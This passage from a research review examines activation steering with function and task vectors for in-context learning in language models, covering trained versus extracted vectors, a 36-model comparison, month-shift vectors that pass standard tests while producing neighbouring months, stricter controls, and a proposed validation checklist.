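The second term is small only if that state contains the whole task, so training changes the model's weights until it does. Extracted vectors then worked nearly as well as examples, provided ℓ was a middle or late layer, and the model got no worse at learning from examples. One state could evidently always hold the task, which isn't surprising since the task is only six numbers, but ordinary training didn't require the model to store all of it there.

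These models also did better on some unfamiliar prompts. In a task with answers of the form a·x + b (keeping only the remainder after division by 1,000), they adapted much better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. In linear regression, they did only slightly better on a changed task. The method trains the whole model, so we can't use it to determine whether a vector from an existing model such as Llama failed because of how it was extracted.

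### Trained vectors in new prompts

None of the four papers repeats Nadaf's test of moving vectors between prompt wordings, so there is little evidence about how portable trained vectors are. Saglam and colleagues' sentiment result suggests they may not be very portable, since accuracy fell by more than 80 points without the shuffled examples. Their results on numerical tasks were more encouraging. Small GPT-2 models made larger errors on prompts longer than any they had seen in training, but the trained weights largely prevented this. Training the weights on prompts about 1.4 times the models' original training length was enough for even longer ones.

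Yang et al. applied a vector from SNLI, a sentence-comparison task, to the other tasks. It scored 46.2% on RTE, which has nearly the same prompt, and at most 1.3% on the rest. They conclude that transfer depends on shared labels, which seems right. But 46.2% is no better than guessing between RTE's two labels, "true" and "false". Some of the errors could be "maybe" answers, which SNLI also allows. The vector clearly carries information about what kind of answer to give, but the score doesn't show that it carries information about how to compare the sentences.

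Adding vectors worked better. Yang et al. added a vector for English-to-French translation to one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. With the sum, the model could turn "actor" into "actrice", and it was more accurate on this combined task than when prompted with examples.

### What the model can do and what it does

A trained vector shows what a model can be made to do, which may differ from what it does when it reads examples. For example, Llama 2 7B labeled sentences as objective or subjective with only 54.5% accuracy when given 30 examples, which is close to chance. Kwon and colleagues' W·h, which imitates the prompt's predictions, scored 50.3%. I2CL, an earlier method that adds vectors at every layer and uses correct answers to tune their strengths, reached 81.6%, so the model was capable of the task even though the examples didn't bring it out. Training on correct answers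 is therefore better for getting the task done, but studying in-context learning requires a method that also reproduces its failures.

Kwon and colleagues also fitted a matrix that moves Qwen 2.5 7B's predictions toward those of the 72B version. This raised accuracy on the same labeling task to 90.2%, compared with 76.0% when the small model was given ten examples. The update must contain information that the small model didn't get from its own examples.

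Yang et al. argue that their vectors capture the essence of in-context learning because they move the model's states toward those produced by a few-shot prompt. On movie reviews, they measured whether the state decodes to the correct label, how far that label scores above the wrong one, and how closely the state aligns with both labels. Almost any intervention that produced correct answers would improve these measures. They also trained five vectors for each task, and in Llama-3.1-8B these were only moderately similar. Different vectors can evidently work for the same task, so training doesn't identify the one the model normally uses, if there is one. Saglam et al. likewise describe their weights as approximations of the ones the model uses, but they found no meaningful pattern in them.

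One could test whether the model relies on the trained vector's direction by removing that direction from the model's state while it reads examples, as Laiyk and colleagues did with extracted translation vectors. If accuracy stays the same, the model probably doesn't rely on it.

### The hardest cases remain untested

None of these papers trains a vector for a two-way mapping, such as the letter-case task of Dong and colleagues, or for structured output, such as the JSON from car advertisements. There doesn't seem to be a published attempt elsewhere. In the closest results, Nguyen and colleagues' vector trained on French antonyms clearly beat the sum of two simpler vectors, but Jhingran's trained vector for antonyms did much worse than examples. A single vector might lack the capacity for Jhingran's task, or training may have missed a better vector.

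Training a vector on two-way mappings, such as swapping letter case, would help decide between the explanations for why extracted vectors fail on them. If a single vector can only act as a rank-one matrix, training shouldn't help much. If extraction fails because it averages two opposite directions, a trained vector could succeed, since it doesn't have to be an average. The test should use letters left out of the training set, so that memorization can't explain a success.

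The JSON task would not need a new method either, because Yang et al. already average the loss over all the tokens of an answer. A vector trained at the arrow on whole JSON objects might produce them correctly, which would mean that the failure Tikhonov et al. reported came from extraction. If the trained vector failed even with plenty of data and a search over layers, the case that the task needs several vectors would be much stronger.

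## How results vary between models, and vectors that carry the wrong task

Most of the experiments so far used between one and a dozen models. In a study published at ACL 2025, Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 open models from 14 families, including GPT-J, Pythia, Mistral, Gemma 2, OLMo, Falcon 3 and several generations of Llama and Qwen. The models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. This study is the best evidence on whether results from one model carry over to another.

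### Thirty-six models and eleven tasks

The tasks were antonyms, past tenses, country–capital, and translation to and from English for French, Spanish, German and Italian. Da Silva and colleagues scored each vector by how much of the model's few-shot accuracy it restored:

recovery = accuracy on bare queries with the vector / accuracy with five examples

The function vectors came in two versions. The default version used settings close to Todd and colleagues', with few heads and a strength of 1. The other came from a search over eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. Both versions and the task vectors used the best layer for each model and task. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached each level of recovery.

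| Method | 50% recovery | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, fewer than half of the function vectors restored at least half of the five-example accuracy. The search raised that share a lot, but about a quarter of the vectors still fell short.

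These figures are probably a little too high. In a model with 32 layers, the full search covers up to 2,048 settings, and the reported score is the best of them on the same 50 test words. Recovery also counts answers the model gets right without any intervention. GPT-J gives 43% of antonyms correctly on Hendel and colleagues' bare arrow prompts, so an intervention that changed nothing would reach 50% recovery unless accuracy with five examples was above 86%.

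The paper's summary says that many models showed no improvement and some got worse, but this covers a third method, DoLa, as well as function vectors and task vectors. DoLa tries to make answers more factual by comparing a model's predictions at different layers. The paper doesn't count how many models failed with function vectors or task vectors, so the shares in the table are the best available evidence.

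### What varies, and what might explain it

Da Silva and colleagues found that translation out of English was the only type of task on which function vectors did poorly in many models. Todd and colleagues also reported low scores for translation into French, even in Llama 2 70B. Otherwise, Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern in which tasks worked in which models.

The number of heads needed to build an effective vector varied widely between models. For country–capital in GPT-J, a vector built from 2 of the model's 448 heads came close to the best result. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the same task needed 128 of 1,024 heads before the vector had much effect, and accuracy kept rising up to 512. Todd and colleagues' choice of ten heads therefore suits the model they developed it on, but it would make Mistral look almost impossible to steer. The best layer and strength also differed between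 models.

Task vectors worked better in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven of the tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors didn't always work well in large models, and did especially poorly in Gemma 2 27B. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in base models, while task vectors usually worked the same or worse after post-training.

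Da Silva and colleagues did not find the cause of the failures. They compared the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size, the type of attention and several other design choices, but none of these matched the pattern of failures. They also suspected a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text. OLmo checkpoints from before and after that stage behaved alike, but this test measured how word probabilities develop across layers, which matters more for DoLa than for vectors. The amount and quality of training data may still explain the failures, but the researchers could not test this.

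They conclude that the methods rest on flawed assumptions, in particular that a few heads carry the task. That seems right for Mistral on country–capital, but it goes too far as a conclusion about steering with vectors in general. Better settings alone raised the share of function vectors with at least 90% recovery from 20% to 52%, and Yang et al. got good results from trained vectors at a layer where extracted ones did badly. A low score in a new model is therefore weak evidence that no vector would work there. However, nobody can yet predict the right settings for a model without searching for them.

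### Month vectors that pass three tests

A vector can raise accuracy while making the model do something other than the intended task, which is harder to notice than a low score. An informal forum post from 2026 describes a clear example and includes published code. It covers only one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and one family of tasks, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

Each of the twelve tasks shifts a month forward by k months, with k from 0 to 11, and has its own function vector. With k = 3, for example, March becomes June. Without a vector or examples, the model repeats the month in the query. That is right only for k = 0, so average accuracy across the twelve tasks is 1/12, or 8.3%, the same as picking months at random.

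The experimenters extracted vectors from prompts whose example inputs came from all twelve months, from nine of them, or from a run of four or six consecutive months. They then applied three common tests:

1. The model can do the task from the examples. Even on its weakest shift, accuracy was at least 38%, and it didn't drop on months missing from the examples.
2. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts agree. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.98.
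3. Adding the vector improves the output. The vectors from September–December prompts, which turned out to be the worst, raised average accuracy on bare queries from 8% to 26%.

All the vectors passed, but when the experimenters read the outputs, they found that many vectors produced a month next to the one in the query, regardless of the shift k. For example, with a shift of five months and the query "October", the right answer is "March", but a vector from the September–December prompts would typically give "September" or "November".

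To measure this, they computed a margin:

margin = share of correct answers − share of neighboring months

They left out k = 0, 1 and 11, where the correct answer is the query month itself or one of its neighbors. Scores would range from −1 for a vector that always gave a neighbor to +1 for one that always gave its task's answer.

| Months used in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, weakest shift | Margin |
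|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

In the last row, 95% of the outputs were neighbors and about 1% were correct. The experimenters also tried 672 combinations of layer and strength on the faulty vectors, and none gave a positive margin.

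Average accuracy can triple even if most of the vectors fail. If the vectors for k = 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, average accuracy would be 3/12 = 25%, close to the 26% in the third test. A modest improvement on every shift could produce the same average.

The other two tests were unlikely to catch the error. The first checks only the model, which can attend to the examples while it answers. The second checks whether extracting twice gives the same vector, which can happen even when the vector is wrong. All twelve vectors also shared a large component, so a high cosine similarity was easy to get.

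### What the faulty vectors carry

The experimenters blame a lack of variety in the examples. Each prompt had the same number of examples, but prompts that drew on only a few consecutive months repeated the same few inputs. Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is nearly a weighted sum of one-example vectors. If so, repeating an example mostly adds the same vector again, which would fit the experimenters' explanation.

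The table doesn't separate the effect of low variety from the effect of using consecutive months. All four sets with negative margins are runs of consecutive months, while the two with positive margins are not short runs. Prompts that use only January, April, July and October would have just as little variety but no neighboring months. If their vectors worked, that would suggest the negative margins come from using consecutive months.

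The post also describes the faulty vectors as performing a different task, "give a neighboring month", but they may carry something vaguer. The outputs in the worst set were split about evenly between the month before and the month after, so the vector doesn't specify a direction. Perhaps it only makes the model answer with a different month, and the model picks a close one because k is missing. That would be similar to the results on everyday tasks, where vectors got the format right more often than the answer.

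Even the vectors from all twelve months were far from reliable, with a margin of only +0.35. Task vectors extracted with Hendel and colleagues' method did worse, with negative margins for every set of months. So the experiment doesn't show that varied examples are enough to get a good vector.

### Random vectors are too easy to beat

A common control is to add a random vector of the same length, but if that vector does nothing, this doesn't establish that the original carries its task. A vector from another task is a much stricter control, because it may also make the model tend to answer in the right form.

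*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that the function vector for the target task had a normalized effect of 0.824 in a Llama model, while four comparison vectors ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random vector had an effect of 0.175, but three structured comparison vectors had larger effects than the target vector, from 0.612 to 0.665. Testing only the random vector in Qwen would have made the effect look specific to the task.

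The same paper changes which output labels the model should use while keeping the task fixed. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect didn't reverse with them. This suggests that the vector partly favored particular outputs. Changing the labels is a useful test for any task with a small set of answers.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) includes such controls in a stricter experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The operations were "next", "previous" and "mirror image" in a list of 16 numbers, letters or binary strings. For the number 3, Shan subtracted the model's state when asked for the next number from its state when asked for the previous one. Shan then added this difference to a prompt asking for the letter after "i", to test whether the model's answer would shift from "j" toward "h". Shan computed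 a separate difference for each input, so this isn't a single vector for the whole task.

For numbers and letters, the difference between the two operations' vectors moved the model 55% of the way from one answer to the other. Differences from the wrong pair of operations moved it about 29%, and random vectors moved it about 3%. Roughly half of the effect therefore didn't depend on using the right pair.

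Shan planned to test 36 combinations of wording, lists and operations, and only this one passed both the first round and a second round on inputs held back until then. In most of the other 35, the model couldn't do the operations reliably enough to test, so those don't count as failures. Six combinations qualified in the second round, and three of them passed it. This is one researcher's result from one model, but the gap between the two controls agrees with the Qwen result above.

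### Averages hide examples that get worse

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 queries correctly. Adding a vector corrects 35 of the wrong answers and makes 10 of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rises to 65%, but the model now fails on a quarter of the queries it answered correctly without the vector.

Steering vectors for broader behaviors often have inconsistent effects across inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of prompts for extracting them. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between examples and was often the opposite of the one intended. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* also reports large differences between inputs, and finds that for some concepts, much of the effect comes from biases unrelated to the concept.

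Nadaf notes that the good averages in the tests across wordings could also hide harm to individual queries.

### A procedure for checking a vector

These results suggest a fairly short check for anyone who extracts a vector:

1. **Vary the examples.** Use many different inputs, and report how many distinct ones each prompt contains.
2. **Hold out inputs.** Choose the layer, strength and number of heads on one set of queries, then measure accuracy on queries that played no part in the choice or the extraction.
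3. **Read the outputs and test rival rules.** List simpler rules that could produce the same gain, such as copying the query or giving a related word. Then count how often each rule matches the output, using only queries where the rules give different answers.
4. **Add vectors from other tasks.** Give them the same length as the original, and include a random vector as well. If another task's vector works equally well, the gain doesn't come from the intended task.
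5. **Compare each query before and after.** Report how many answers the vector corrected and how many it spoiled, along with the average. If the task has several versions, such as the twelve shifts, report each one separately.
6. **Repeat it in several model families.** Search for new settings in each model, since the original ones may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the task.

The third step usually needs no new runs because the outputs already exist. For Nguyen and colleagues' synonym-then-French task, it would mean scoring only words whose French translation differs from their synonym's.
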